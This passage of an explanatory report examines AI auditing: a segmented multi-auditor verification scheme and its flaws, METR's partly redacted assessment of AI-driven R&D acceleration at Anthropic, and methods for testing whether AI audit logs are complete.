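4. A segment passes if enough auditors approve it, and the weighted results for all segments decide whether the trace passes.
5. A blockchain, a shared hash-chained record that no single party controls, stores the votes and outcomes. The trace itself stays elsewhere.

In the paper's example, 10% of human auditors are malicious and always vote wrongly, and the honest ones are wrong 30% of the time, so a human vote on one segment is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A majority of five such auditors is right about 73% of the time, and a majority of 15 about 85%. Combining many segments raises reliability further, and Huang and colleagues calculate an accuracy above 99.99% for some choices of the final threshold.

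That calculation assumes that auditors make their mistakes independently. Language models often share misconceptions, and people who see the same misleading segment may well make the same mistake. In tests across several models and question sets, the system described in the 2026 version was 72.4% accurate, which Huang and colleagues report as 4 to 18% above the alternatives. The theoretical and measured figures aren't exactly comparable, but the large difference between them is a reason not to rely on the theoretical one.

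Payments are meant to keep auditors honest. With the example settings, an honest human auditor gains 3 units per segment on average and a malicious one loses 4. But the system needs a way to decide which votes were correct. If it uses the majority's verdict, it pays auditors to agree with the majority even when the majority is wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that some errors are visible only in the whole trace. In the earlier example of a weekly dose of zelmorin, the trace does not account for a passage that raises the dose on the fourth day. An auditor who sees only the multiplication, or only the quotation from the leaflet, will correctly approve that segment, because neither contains the mistake. The more the system splits a trace to protect the vendor, the more of these errors it will probably miss. Auditors could find them by pooling their segments, but they could then also rebuild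 the trace that the vendor wanted to protect.

### Evidence that an evaluator saw and readers did not

An auditor can also have access to data that the people relying on the audit do not. In autumn 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to a committee of the British Parliament, summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI.

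According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

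Readers of the assessment know that evidence is missing and roughly what kind, which is much better than an audit log that gives no sign of an unlogged event. But a second opinion would be most useful on the redacted evidence. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it, so another evaluator with the same evidence might reasonably have reached a different figure.

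The British committee asked about the redactions, and in a letter on December 4 Anthropic declined to give it the full report or the omitted information. In the letter, White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepts that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and calls it a trade-off. The commercial concern is real, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a second evaluator bound by confidentiality, who could test METR's reading without publishing anything.

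Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August 2026, shows how much a published version can leave out without being false. It described the boost that AI gave the company's research as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

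A threshold also hides how close a trust score is to the cut-off. "Below 2" is correct for both 1.2 and 1.97, just as "not supported" is correct for both 0.05 and 0.49 with a cut-off of 0.5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version had little reason to suspect that the result was so close.

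A report can also omit evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. The report summarised the results without publishing the underlying material, and METR did not review whether that omission was appropriate. Counting redactions would therefore understate how much a reader has to take on trust.

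### How complete logs are in practice

Very few people seem to have directly measured how complete AI systems' audit logs are. The EU's logging requirements don't apply yet, so regulators haven't inspected logs under them, and companies rarely publish their own logs.

The nearest evidence comes from medical devices. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Only 9.0% of the documents contained a prospective study of how the device performed after it went on sale. This suggests that public evidence about how AI systems behave in use is thin, even in a closely regulated field. It doesn't measure logging, since a manufacturer could keep excellent logs and never run such a study.

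Konrad and colleagues propose a standard for deciding whether an organisation may use an AI system for a particular purpose. It has six components, including monitoring, a named responsible party and a way for affected people to appeal. The result depends on the weakest component, so strong monitoring can't make up for the lack of an appeal. The same rule makes sense for log entries, because an auditor can't rerun a request without the prompt, even if the log has every other field.

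An auditor can estimate how complete a log is without the operator's help by sending requests through the ordinary service and later looking for them in the log. If all of 200 planted requests are there, the share of missing entries is probably below about 1.5%, since a higher share would have had at least a 95% chance of leaving a gap. The planted requests have to look like ordinary ones, or the operator could take special care to log them. The auditor can then pick some entries at random, rebuild each request from the log alone and run it again. If a request can't be rebuilt, the auditor learns which field is missing.
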